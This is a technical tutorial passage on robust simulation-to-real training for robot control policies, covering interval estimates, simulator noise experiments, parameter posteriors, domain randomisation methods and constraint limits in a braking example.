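The confidence interval is the right choice if the 25 numbers are repeated readings of one floor and the robot will work only there. The standard deviation of 0.05 then reflects noise in the measuring device, and a tolerance interval would train the policy on variation that the floor doesn't have. Neither interval accounts for a constant error, such as a device that always reads 0.05 too high. The engineer has to bound that error separately, for example by testing the device on a surface of known friction.

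The tolerance interval depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed, because it estimates the tails of the distribution. Without that assumption, the engineer could use the range from the lowest to the highest measurement. With 25 floors, there is only a 36% chance that this range contains at least 95% of all floors. The engineer would need to measure 93 floors to be 95% confident that it does.

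Covering every parameter at once also gets harder as the number of parameters grows. If ten independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing their parameter, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Raising each interval's coverage to 99.5% guarantees at least 95% overall, even if the errors are dependent.

### The 1995 noise experiment

Sensor noise also has a measurable level, and a simulator can have too much or too little of it. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested both errors in 1995 on the Khepera, the small wheeled robot that Jakobi later used for the T-maze. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot's motors, infrared sensors and light sensors, then evolved neural-network controllers in it at three noise levels: no noise, noise with the standard deviation they had observed, and noise with twice that standard deviation.

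The robot had two tasks. In obstacle avoidance, it had to drive fast and straight around a 50 cm square arena containing four cylinders. In light seeking, it had to reach a 60-watt desk lamp at the far end of a 110 by 70 cm arena. The team ran evolution five times for each task and noise level, for 30 runs in total. Each run consisted of 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials, with random starting orientations.

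They then copied the evolved controllers to the real robot and scored them out of 10. The behaviour score rates how good the controller was in simulation. The correspondence score rates how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated robot's.

| Task and noise level | Behaviour, five runs | Average | Correspondence, five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, none | 5, 3, 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 | 6.2 |
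| Obstacle avoidance, observed | 8, 5, 4, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance, double | 4, 8, 4, 5, 3 | 4.8 | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking, none | 6, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 6.4 | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking, observed | 5, 8, 9, 7, 5 | 6.8 | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking, double | 7, 5, 3, 8, 6 | 5.8 | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 5.4 |

Observed noise gave the highest averages on both scores in both tasks. Without noise, one obstacle-avoiding robot learned to turn by exactly 90 degrees each time and circled the arena forever. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted out of this loop. Its controller was blind on one side, and it hit obstacles.

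Double noise produced its own exploit. One light-seeking controller used a sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive the wheels together. In the simulator, noise regularly raised both readings at once, which moved the robot forward. This rarely happened on the real robot, which jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The controller scored 7 for its simulated behaviour and 2 for correspondence.

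This evidence is limited because the scores are the team's own subjective judgements and, with five runs per condition, their ranges overlap a lot. Jakobi and colleagues also call it a coincidence that one noise level was best for both scores. Zero noise favoured strategies that scored extremely well or badly depending on the starting position, while double noise made the scores of identical controllers vary too much to compare reliably during evolution.

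Both failures described above depended on a noise level that stayed fixed during training. An engineer who is unsure of the level can draw a new one for each episode instead of adding extra noise to be safe. If the noise is normally distributed, 25 readings give a 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation of about 0.78 to 1.39 times the estimate. Drawing from that interval accounts for the uncertainty, and a controller that needs twice the estimated noise would fail in every episode.

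### Fitting several parameters at once

Some parameters, such as joint damping, are hard to measure directly. In system identification, the engineer records the real system's motion and looks for the simulator parameters that reproduce it best, usually by minimising the squared prediction error. If the predictions depend linearly on the parameters, the fit also gives their uncertainty. Stack the measurements into a vector

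y = Φθ + e,

where θ holds the parameters, Φ is a matrix computed from the recorded motion, and e is independent noise with variance σ². The least-squares estimate then has the covariance matrix

Σ = σ² (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹.

The diagonal of the covariance matrix gives the variance of each parameter, and the other entries describe how errors in different parameters vary together. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* notes that rigid-body dynamics are linear in certain combinations of masses, inertias and lengths, and that engineers can use the covariance to define a normal distribution for training.

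According to the same review, most domain randomisation methods draw every parameter independently. This can fill the perturbation set with systems that the recordings rule out. Suppose a cart's mass m and motor strength k, both expressed relative to nominal, could each be off by 20%. The recordings show only the acceleration, which is proportional to k/m, and put k/m within 2% of 1. A heavy cart with a strong motor fits the data as well as a light cart with a weak one.

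Independent draws would let k/m range from 0.67 to 1.5, and only about 10% of them would match the recordings. The engineer can instead draw m from its full range, draw k/m between 0.98 and 1.02, and multiply the two to get k. These draws still cover every cart that fits the data, but the policy no longer trains on carts that accelerate 50% too fast.

The link between the two parameters holds only under the conditions in which the recordings were made. If the cart later carries a load, its mass rises while its motor stays the same. The load's mass therefore needs its own range, and is added to the cart's mass after the two parameters are drawn.

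### A posterior over simulator parameters

A posterior distribution over the parameters can have any shape, whereas a covariance matrix can describe only one elliptical cloud of plausible values. The posterior combines a prior, which is how plausible each value was before the recordings, with how well each value explains the recordings.

Computing it normally requires the probability of the recorded motion under each parameter value, and most simulators can't supply that. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, avoid this by learning from simulated examples:

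1. Draw many parameter vectors θ from a proposal distribution p̃(θ) and run the simulator with each.
2. Reduce each run to a few summary statistics x, such as the mean and variance of the changes in state.
3. Fit a model q(θ | x) that takes the statistics as input and outputs a mixture of normal distributions over the parameters.
4. Compute the same statistics from the real recordings, x_r, and feed them to the model.

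If the proposal differs from the prior p(θ), the posterior needs a correction:

p̂(θ | x_r) ∝ q(θ | x_r) · p(θ) / p̃(θ).

The engineer then trains the policy on simulator variants drawn from this posterior. For worst-case training, the engineer can use a region that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Given these recordings and this prior, the region has a 95% chance of containing the true parameters. This differs from a 95% confidence region, which comes from a procedure that produces a region containing the true parameters for 95% of possible datasets. If the prior excludes the true value, the posterior will exclude it too, however much data the engineer collects.

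In their first example, Ramos and colleagues used a cart balancing a pole of unknown mass and length, and gave both unknowns a uniform prior from 0.1 to 2.0. They trained the model on 1,000 simulations. The posterior had several peaks because a long, light pole and a short, heavy one can produce the same motion.

Their accuracy measure was the logarithm of the probability density that the posterior gives to the true value. With their preferred model, this averaged 0.97 for the pole's mass and −0.61 for its length, where the uniform prior does hardly worse at −0.64. The posterior was therefore informative about mass but nearly useless for length, and an engineer who saw only the mass result could easily trust the posterior too much.

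They also compared policies for a simulated arm that moves a puck, using a prior that ranged over friction values from 0.1 to 1.0. When the arm could keep pushing the puck and correct its mistakes, training on the whole prior worked very well. When it had to slide the puck to a distant target with one push, a policy trained this way did very badly, because each friction value needs a different push. Training on the narrow posterior gave higher rewards near the true friction. Tighter bounds therefore help most when the policy cannot correct itself.

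The "real" recordings in all these tests came from the same simulator with hidden parameter values, so the tests show that the method can find parameters when the simulator is otherwise correct. The tests score the density at the true value, not coverage. To check coverage, an engineer can repeat the inference for many known parameter values and count how often the 95% region contains the true one.

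### Recordings from a different policy

The recordings usually come from a different policy than the one being trained. Ramos and colleagues gathered the puck data with a separate policy trained at a single friction value. Such a policy may never visit the conditions that matter later.

Suppose a robot's drag is a straight-line function of speed, and the recorded speeds average 0.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The standard error of the fitted drag at speed v is proportional to

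√(1 + ((v − 0.5) / 0.2)²).

The model error at 2 m/s is 7.6 times as large as at 0.5 m/s. An uncertainty range based on the error at typical recorded speeds would be far too narrow for a policy that learns to drive fast.

The calculation also assumes that drag increases linearly with speed, which can't be tested with recordings made only at low speeds. The safest remedy is to record the newly trained policy running on the real system for short, supervised periods, add those recordings to the data, and refit the simulator. This may take several rounds, because each retrained policy can reach new speeds or positions.

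### Errors that no parameter can absorb

Parameter uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even when the simulator has the wrong equations. Suppose the real drag in newtons is v², where v is speed in m/s, but the simulator uses c · v. Recordings at about 1 m/s give c ≈ 1, and with thousands of them the interval for c might narrow to [0.99, 1.01]. At 3 m/s, every simulator in that interval predicts a drag of about 3 N, but the real drag is 9 N. A policy that drives at 3 m/s would exploit this error in every simulator in a perturbation set built from that interval.

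Resampling the data also fails to capture errors in the simulator's form. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, build an ensemble by repeatedly drawing recorded episodes at random with replacement and fitting a simulator to each sample. Each simulator keeps its own fitted combination of parameters, which preserves the correlations between parameters. They use the ensemble to choose between learning algorithms, and in simple tests with only 25 recorded rewards it led to better choices than a single fitted simulator. But they assume that the simulator has the right form, and they state that the ensemble's spread reflects only the limited data and vanishes as the data grow.

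Residuals measure the error that remains after fitting. The engineer starts the simulator in each recorded state, applies the recorded action, and subtracts the simulated next state from the real one. The recordings for this step must be separate from those used in the fit, or the residuals will look too small.

An engineer can convert a residual into a disturbance for training. For a 1 kg cart and a step of 20 ms, a velocity residual of 0.01 m/s corresponds to an unexplained acceleration of 0.5 m/s², or a force of 0.5 N. Sensor noise and parameter errors also contribute to residuals, and the engineer should subtract their share if training already simulates them. For example, training with both a wide friction range and a disturbance that includes the effects of wrong friction would count the same error twice.

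To get a bound with 95% coverage, the engineer can record 19 separate runs and take the largest residual across all of them. A twentieth run then has a 95% chance of staying within that bound, because each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the largest residual. This works for any distribution of residuals, but the new run must come from the same conditions and policy as the old ones, so a bound measured in slow driving is weak evidence about errors in fast driving. Treating thousands of steps from one run as independent samples would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

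The pattern of the residuals matters as well as their size. If the 0.01 m/s error always has the same sign, it moves the cart about 1 m off course in 100 steps. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s, the typical deviation is only about 0.12 m. The training perturbations should therefore combine a constant part and a changing part in the same proportions as the recorded residuals.

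### The L1 radius for transition probabilities

When a task has a finite set of outcomes, such as a grasp that holds, slips or fails, the engineer can bound the transition probabilities directly. These bounds set the radius of the rectangular uncertainty sets in a robust Markov decision process.

Suppose the real system takes an action in a given state n times. Let p be the true probabilities of the S possible next states and p̂ the observed frequencies. Their L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The positive and negative differences cancel out, so each kind makes up half of that sum, and

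‖p̂ − p‖₁ = 2 · max_A [p̂(A) − p(A)],

where A runs over all groups of next states. The maximum occurs when A contains exactly the states that came up more often than they should have.

For a single group A, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, gives

Pr[p̂(A) − p(A) ≥ ψ/2] ≤ exp(−nψ²/2).

There are 2^S groups, but the empty group and the group of all states always have a difference of zero. Adding the bounds for the other 2^S − 2 groups limits the chance that the L1 distance reaches ψ to (2^S − 2) · exp(−nψ²/2). Setting this equal to the permitted failure probability δ and solving for ψ gives

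ψ = √( (2/n) · ln((2^S − 2)/δ) ).

With S = 4, δ = 0.05 and n = 400, the logarithm is ln 280 ≈ 5.63 and the radius ψ is about 0.17. An adversary with this radius can move about 8.4 percentage points of probability from good outcomes to bad ones. Halving the radius takes four times as many samples.

This guarantee covers one state and one action. A simulator with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 such pairs, and with a 5% failure rate for each, up to 500 sets could be expected to miss the true probabilities. A policy may find and exploit these errors. To make all the sets contain the true probabilities at once with 95% probability, the engineer divides δ by 10,000. With 400 samples per pair, this raises the radius from 0.17 to 0.27. Keeping the radius at 0.17 would take about 1,050 samples per pair, or more than 10 million in total.

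The calculation still assumes that the engineer knows which four next states are possible. If any of the 1,000 states could follow, the radius at 400 samples becomes 1.88. The largest possible L1 distance is 2, so the set excludes almost nothing.

In their experiments, Petrik and Russell reduce this problem by treating every transition missing from the data as impossible. That is risky for rare failures, because an outcome that never occurs in 400 trials can still have a probability of 0.75%. The legged-robot recordings that contained no falls show how harmful such an omission can be.

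Even with this reduction, the sets were too conservative in their tests. In a one-step problem with five next states, the return estimates were allowed to be too high at most 5% of the time. With the L1 sets, they were never too high in 200 simulated datasets. Choosing the radius from a posterior tightened the estimates, but they were still never too high.

Petrik and Russell explain that a confidence region protects every policy and every possible valuation of the next states, while the engineer needs protection only for the policy the calculation produces. Their alternative builds a set that is safe for a short list of valuations, solves the robust problem, adds the resulting valuation to the list if the set isn't safe for it, and repeats. In the one-step problem, this method failed about 5% of the time, as intended. On two complete tasks, it gave tighter estimates than the other robust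 methods but still never failed. The guarantee applies only to the policy the method returns, so further training would require a new calculation.

*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) similarly aims to choose sets that give the highest guaranteed return at a fixed confidence level. For continuous physics, where total variation distance works poorly, bounds on parameters and residuals are more useful than any of these sets.

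### Uncertainty that shrinks during an episode

A measured range doesn't determine how long a policy stays robust across it, because a policy with memory can learn to rely on a value that the simulator draws only once per episode. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in finance. Its policies hedge options, which are contracts whose payoff depends on a stock's price, by trading the stock to offset the options' gains and losses. In the main example, the uncertain parameter is volatility, the size of the price's random movements.

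If a simulator parameter is drawn once and then held fixed, the policy's remaining uncertainty about it can't increase on average. The uncertainty shrinks to zero if different parameter values produce different distributions of independent observations. Training this way is sensible if the parameter never changes in use, but a market, for example, can become more volatile long after the policy has settled on an estimate of its volatility.

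Their remedy keeps the same range, but the simulator now redraws the parameter with a small probability α at every step. They also let the policy observe prices for a while before it trades. The policy's average uncertainty then settles at a constant level, which they call stationary ambiguity.

With α = 0.01, about half of the 64-day training paths contain no redraw. Mueller and colleagues trained one policy this way and another with a fixed draw per path. On fresh paths from either simulator, the two policies' risk scores differed by at most 0.04, where typical scores were about 10. The gap widened when the team tested both policies on 64 days at one volatility followed by a switch to another. In the pairing of volatilities where redrawing helped most, the redraw policy had a risk of 14.94 and the fixed-draw policy 16.42. In the pairing where it did worst, the risks were 5.93 and 5.42.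 Redrawing thus raises risk when conditions stay calm, and its benefit barely shows in an average over ordinary simulated paths.

The team also tested the policies on real share prices from 2016 to 2025, using a volatility distribution fitted to data from 2006 to 2015. For four of the ten option types, all methods performed similarly, though the fixed-draw policy did slightly better. For the other six, the policy trained with redraws had the lowest risk. In the 10% of periods with the largest changes in volatility, the redraw policy was best overall, and a simple formula based on recent volatility beat the fixed-draw policy on five of the ten types. The test periods overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent periods would.

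These results may only partly apply to robots, because a robot's actions affect what it learns about the floor or its load, whereas a hedging policy in this study can't influence prices. Uncertainty can also be constant without being realistic, since a simulator whose parameter is always known meets the definition of constant uncertainty.

Engineers also need evidence to choose α. Mueller and colleagues found that very small values gave almost the same policy as a fixed draw, while very large ones hurt performance at constant volatility. For a robot, the engineer can estimate α by counting how often conditions change in recordings of normal use. If a cleaning robot crosses onto a different floor every 40 seconds on average and issues 50 commands a second, α should be about 1/2,000 per step. Each new draw then comes from the tolerance interval for the 25 floors.

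## Adjusting the bounds by how the policy performs

Sometimes no measured bounds are available, or they allow such a wide range of perturbations that no policy learns anything. Several methods therefore choose the bounds based on how well the policy performs. Some widen the bounds as long as the policy keeps succeeding in simulation. Others search for the bounds that produce the best policy on the real system.

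### Widening a range while the policy succeeds

OpenAI's method, automatic domain randomisation, comes from Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Policy training starts from a single simulator, calibrated on the real hand. Each parameter has a uniform range, which at first has zero width. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a parameter and one end of its range at random. Set the parameter to that end and draw all the others from their current ranges.
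2. Run the policy and store its score, the number of goals it reached in the episode.
3. When that end has collected m scores, average them. If the average is at least t_H, move the end outwards by a fixed step Δ. If it is at most t_L, move the end inwards by Δ. Then clear the stored scores.

In between, ordinary training episodes draw every parameter from its current range. The policy has a memory. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesise that once the ranges are too wide for the network to memorise a solution for each variant, it learns to adapt during the episode.

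The resulting policy solved a Rubik's cube with a real robot hand. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, collected over several months in which the team also improved the simulator and changed the network. Recalibrating the simulated hand improved performance significantly by itself, so the widening rule doesn't account for all of the policy's success.

The rule tests one edge at a time, which leaves the corners of the perturbation set poorly tested. For example, the earlier exploit earns 0 when friction is in its lowest tenth and delay is in its highest tenth, and 15 otherwise. With friction fixed at its low end, the exploit fails for only a tenth of the delays and averages 13.5. If t_H is 10, this average is above the threshold, so the range keeps growing.

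### The widest distribution with a required success rate

DORAEMON, introduced by Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, adjusts all the parameters' distributions together. The engineer defines what counts as a successful episode and chooses a success rate α. The method then looks for the distribution ν of simulator variants that solves

maximise H(ν), subject to G(π, ν) ≥ α.

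H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is (for a uniform range, it is the logarithm of the width). G is the probability that policy π succeeds in a variant drawn from ν. To keep the distribution from changing abruptly, each update also limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one.

The method estimates G without extra simulator runs. It reuses the K latest training episodes and gives each one a weight:

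Ĝ = (1/K) Σ [ν_new(ξₖ) / ν_old(ξₖ)] · sₖ,

where ξₖ holds the parameters of episode k and sₖ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success in a variant that the new distribution would draw twice as often counts double. This estimate can be too optimistic, so when the success rate drops below α, the method first looks for a nearby distribution with a higher success rate, which may mean narrowing the range again.

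Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the method with a cart that must hold its position on a slope of unknown angle. Suppose the cart's motor can push with half the cart's weight, so it can hold any slope up to 30° (sin 30° = 0.5). If the training range is uniform from −W to W, a perfect policy succeeds in 30/W of the episodes. The range can therefore grow to about ±33° with α = 0.9 and to ±60° with α = 0.5, where half of the training slopes are too steep to hold.

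In the main robot experiment, an arm had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. Training varied 17 parameters. The table compares DORAEMON with training on the full ranges from the start, with automatic domain randomisation, and with LSDR, an earlier method that steers the training distribution towards a given reference range.

| Training | Success in simulation, full ranges | Success on the real arm |
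|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 4 of 30 |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0 of 30 |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| LSDR | 38% | 14 of 30 |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 of 30 |

DORAEMON's lead over LSDR is only four trials and could be luck. The failure of full-range training is much clearer, since none of its ten policies learned any meaningful behaviour. DORAEMON's results show that a policy can succeed in two thirds of the same variants, so the full ranges were too hard only as a starting point.

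The definition of success matters as much as α. On Hopper, Tiboni and colleagues required a return of 1,400, 1,600 or 1,800. With a lower requirement, the method widened the distribution further but let performance fall more, so setting the requirement too low produces a mediocre policy.

### A worst-case budget that grows during training

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to worst-case training. Their perturbation set contains every transition rule within a KL divergence ρ of the nominal one at each state and action. Training starts with a small ρ and moves towards a target ρ* by the rule

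ρₜ₊₁ = ρₜ − λ [ γβ̄/(1 − γ) + 2κ(ρₜ − ρ*) ].

Here λ is a step size and κ sets how strongly the target affects the update. A second network estimates β, how much a slightly larger budget reduces performance at a given state and action, and β̄ is its average. The term γβ̄/(1 − γ) estimates how fast the worst-case return falls as ρ grows. The budget therefore rises quickly when extra robustness lowers this return only a little, and slowly or not at all when it lowers it a lot.

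The two terms can balance before the budget reaches its target. Setting the bracket to zero gives

ρ = ρ* − γβ̄ / (2κ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and β̄ = 0.01, a run with a target budget of 1 settles at about 0.5 when κ = 1 and about 0.95 when κ = 10. Results from this method should include the budget that training reached, which may be lower than the target.

Satheesh and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with three learning algorithms. Across all perturbation tests, its returns averaged 24.1% above those of the second-best method. In one of the Hopper comparisons, a large fixed budget (ρ = 1) produced policies less robust than ordinary ones, which had no robust training, though it helped on some other robots. When the test varied the physics by up to 10%, the fixed-budget policies had an average return of 529, compared with 1,083 for ordinary policies and 1,280 for self-paced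 ones. At 50% variation, the averages were 267, 416 and 474.

It is hard to say what a budget of 1 protects against. In a noisy simulator, an adversary with this budget could guarantee any outcome that has a nominal probability of at least 37%. But the paper describes its nominal dynamics as deterministic, and in a deterministic simulator a KL set of any radius contains only the nominal simulator, because every other outcome has probability zero. The paper's gains therefore probably come from the way the learned β changes training, and the number 1 doesn't correspond to any physical error.

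### What the policy tolerates and how wrong the simulator is

In the slope example, DORAEMON's final range depends on the motor's strength and on α, so it would be the same whether the real slope was 2° or 45°. Every rule based on simulated success has this problem, because none uses information about the real system beyond the starting calibration. Such rules give a capable policy a wider range than a weak one, even if the simulator is equally wrong for both.

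An exploit that works in every variant, like the foot that gains energy by sinking into the floor, makes the policy appear more capable, so the range grows faster. A narrow exploit can stop the range from growing. The earlier friction exploit earns 15 within 2% of nominal and 0 elsewhere, while a policy that doesn't use it always earns 10. Automatic domain randomisation widens the friction range to 2%, but the exploiting policy fails just beyond that, so the algorithm moves the edge back.

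Training at the edges might still remove the exploit, but with many parameters, few episodes put any given one at an edge. According to Tiboni and colleagues, the original implementation spent half its training time at the edges. With ten parameters, friction would then be at an edge in about one episode in twenty, and the exploit would still average about 14.

DORAEMON can stall in the same way. Suppose a return of 10 counts as success and the friction range is uniform. The exploit succeeds in 2%/d of the episodes, so the range can grow until d = 2%/α. Average-return training drops the exploit only when d exceeds 3%, which requires α below 2/3. In general, if the exploit earns E and the honest policy H, the range gets wide enough only when

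α < H/E.

Here, requiring a 90% success rate would stop the range at 2.2% and preserve the exploit. Tiboni and colleagues used 50% in all their experiments because it generalised well enough in tests on Hopper. That requirement would be low enough to remove this exploit.

Engineers can avoid this problem by using these rules as training schedules. Where measurements exist, the engineer sets the final ranges from them, uses the rule to control how quickly training approaches those ranges, and treats any range that stops short of its target as an unsolved problem. Without measurements, the final range shows what the policy can tolerate, and the engineer still needs evidence that the real system lies inside it.

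### A curve of return against budget

A graph of performance against budget shows how much performance is lost as the budget grows. To make it, the engineer trains several policies from different random starts at each of five or six budgets, then tests every policy in the nominal simulator and in one fixed set of perturbed variants that plays no part in training. If each policy were tested on its own training range instead, the results would not be comparable, because the test would get harder as the budget grew.

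The table gives an invented curve for the friction exploit, with policies tested at friction values within 10% of nominal. At large budgets, the honest policy becomes cautious and eventually stops learning.

| Training budget | Nominal return | Average return in perturbed variants | Lowest return in perturbed variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 2% | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
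| 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 40% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

As the perturbation budget grows from 2% to 5%, the nominal return drops by a third while the perturbed return more than triples. We would expect this pattern if training removed an exploit, but also if it removed a behaviour that really would work at the nominal friction, so we can't tell from the graph which happened. Both returns are flat from 5% to 10% and fall beyond 20%.

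A fall at the right-hand end means either that no policy can do well across such a wide range or that training failed to find one. The engineer can check by testing the policy trained at 10% on the 40% range. If it beats the policy trained at 40%, training missed a better policy, and a gradual schedule may help. In the box-pushing experiment, DORAEMON's policies showed that training on the full ranges had missed a better policy.

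Many researchers tune the budget by hand and look at only part of this curve. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, are unusually open about their tuning. Their method makes a trained policy more cautious when it runs, without changing its training. A planner predicts future states with a learned simulator and shifts each one by at most a radius r in the direction that lowers its value. They start with r = 0.01 and raise it until nominal performance collapses. Then they make the planner stop earlier in regions where the learned models disagree, and repeat until robustness no longer improves.

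On Hopper with a changed torso mass, robustness was stable at radii from 0.045 to 0.075 and declined at 0.12. The researchers chose 0.06, which is well inside the stable range, so the exact value hardly matters. For Reacher, a simulated arm, they chose 0.3. Neither radius was derived from the learned simulator's prediction error, so a radius of 0.06 may or may not cover that error.

Stopping when nominal return falls is also risky if the policy exploits the simulator. In the invented curve, this rule would end the search at 2%, just before the exploit disappears. Herremans and colleagues lowered this risk by also looking at perturbed returns.

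### Tuning on returns from the real system

If the real system is available for trials, the engineer can choose the training distribution that gives the best real return. This involves two nested optimisations. Let φ describe the distribution of simulator variants, for example by the mean and variance of each parameter. Then

inner loop: θ*(φ) = the policy with the highest average simulated return under φ

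outer loop: φ* = the φ for which θ*(φ) has the highest real return.

Every step of the outer loop requires a complete training run and a few real trials.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, used the cross-entropy method for the outer loop, which generally tries a batch of candidates, keeps the best, and draws the next batch near them. The optimised distributions raised returns by an average of 102% on Hopper and 80% on Walker, a two-legged robot. But the "real" system was a second physics simulator, and the paper doesn't report how many trials the search needed. The starting distributions were also easy to beat, because they gave every parameter a variance of 1 regardless of its scale.

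In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) ran the search on real robots. Their method, Bayesian domain randomisation, fits a statistical model that predicts the real return and its uncertainty from φ. It starts with five random distributions, trains a policy on each, and runs every policy five times on the robot. It then uses the model to choose the distribution with the largest expected improvement, and repeats the process until the return passes a threshold, up to 15 times. A full search takes 20 training runs and about 100 real trials, plus trials of the final policy.

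One task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Each trial takes six seconds, so 100 trials take ten minutes without resets. The other task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and a person had to steady the ball before each trial and enter the score afterwards. Policies trained without randomisation solved both tasks in the nominal simulator but failed on the robots. On the pendulum, ordinary and tuned randomisation both had median returns above the success threshold, but the returns varied much less between training runs with tuning. Tuning also improved the results on the ball task.

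Muratore and colleagues call the search an indirect form of system identification. In a simulated test, it found two hidden masses to within 1% and 4%. For the real pendulum, the final distribution of pole length had a mean of 123 mm and a standard deviation of about 6 mm, compared with a nominal length of 129 mm. They interpret the spread as uncertainty about the length. But a ruler can measure the pole to within a millimetre, so it seems more likely that varying the length compensated for some other error in the simulator. The distribution is therefore poor evidence of the pole's actual length, although it is useful for training.

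Real returns are much better evidence about the policy itself, under the conditions of the trials. A policy that balances one pendulum in a laboratory may still fail on another with a worn bearing. Like the best simulated score, the best real score in the search is biased upwards, so the chosen policy needs new trials before anyone relies on it.

Another problem with using only the real return is that it doesn't distinguish a policy that failed to learn in simulation from one that learned well but didn't transfer. Muratore and colleagues suggest repeating the training when the simulated return is too low. Checking the simulated return before the real trial also keeps some bad policies off the robot, which matters much more for a 100 kg humanoid than for a pendulum.

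### When the justified budget is too large

Suppose a delivery robot has to work on the floors from the earlier example, where 25 measurements gave a tolerance interval for friction of 0.47 to 0.73. Even with a gradual schedule, training succeeds only down to 0.52. Raising the lower limit to 0.52 and calling the policy robust would hide the failure below 0.52. The engineer has four better options, which can be combined.

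More floor measurements would shrink the interval only slightly, so measuring another parameter may be more useful. The policy has to handle every perturbation at once, so halving the motor delay range could make low friction manageable. The edges where automatic domain randomisation stopped show which parameters to look at first.

The engineer can narrow the task by slowing the robot down or keeping it off polished floors. Braking distance is proportional to v²/μ, where v is speed and μ is the coefficient of friction, so a robot that drives 5% slower can stop in the same distance at a μ of 0.47 as it could at 0.52.

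With added sensing, such as a short braking test on each new floor, the policy could adjust its speed to the friction. The test's error would then need its own perturbation range. Memory can also let the policy adapt if early mistakes are harmless, unlike a slip at the top of a staircase. In one of DORAEMON's real trials, a slight touch revealed the box's shifted centre of mass, and the arm moved its gripper before continuing to push.

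The engineer can accept a smaller claim and state that training covered frictions from 0.52 to 0.73 and that, based on the measured average and spread, about 5% of floors have friction below 0.52. The operator then needs a way to recognise those floors and stop the robot before it drives onto them.

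## Training a policy to keep its constraints under shifted conditions

Many tasks have limits on distance, force or speed that are separate from the reward. A policy can earn a high return in every perturbed simulator and still break such a limit, so training has to account for both the limits and the perturbations.

### Braking from 10 m/s

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s and has to stop before a line. Its brakes respond t seconds late, and its sensor places the line e metres too far away. To stop in time, it has to start full braking when the true distance to the line, plus the sensing error, is at least

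v²/(2μg) + v·t + e,

where v is the speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g = 9.81 m/s². The nominal simulator has a friction of 0.7, no delay and exact sensing.

| Conditions | Distance needed | Overrun of a policy that brakes at 7.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 7.3 m | 0 m |
| Friction of 0.5 | 10.2 m | 2.9 m |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 8.3 m | 1.0 m |
| Sensing error of 0.3 m | 7.6 m | 0.3 m |
| All three | 11.5 m | 4.2 m |

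Training in the nominal simulator produces a policy that brakes at 7.3 m, because braking earlier loses time. This policy has no margin. If friction drops from 0.70 to 0.69, it overruns by 11 cm. If friction is as likely to be below 0.70 as above it, the policy overruns in half of its stops. When all three errors occur together, it crosses the line at 6.4 m/s.

Perturbing the simulator won't stop a policy from braking late if the reward depends only on how soon the vehicle gets within half a metre of the line, with no penalty for crossing it. Late braking then gets more reward than cautious braking at every level of friction, delay and sensing error, so training still selects it.

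A policy that is safe in all of these conditions has to start braking at 11.5 m. If it always brakes at full strength, it stops 4.2 m short under nominal conditions and needs another 4.2 seconds to creep to the line at 1 m/s. It can also brake more gently, aim 0.3 m short of the line, and brake harder if it is slowing less than planned. Under nominal conditions, this takes about 0.4 seconds longer than late braking. The vehicle could also keep the braking point at 7.3 m, but it would have to approach 22% slower, at 7.8 m/s.

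### Limits on the average, the peak and the probability

To include a limit in training, the engineer defines a cost c_t for each step, such as the number of metres past the line, and chooses what to restrict:

- average cost: the expected sum of γ^t · c_t over a run must be at most d
- peak cost: the largest c_t in a run must be at most b
- probability of violation: the chance that c_t ever exceeds b must be at most δ

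Which policy is acceptable can depend on which of these limits is used. Suppose policy A overruns in only one stop out of 100, by 5 m, while policy B overruns by 8 cm every time.

| Policy | Average overrun | Peak overrun | Share of stops with an overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 cm | 5 m | 1% |
| B | 8 cm | 8 cm | 100% |

Both policies meet a 10 cm limit on average overrun. Only B meets the same limit on peak overrun, and only A meets a 2% limit on the probability of crossing the line. If a wall stands half a metre behind the line, peak overrun matters most.

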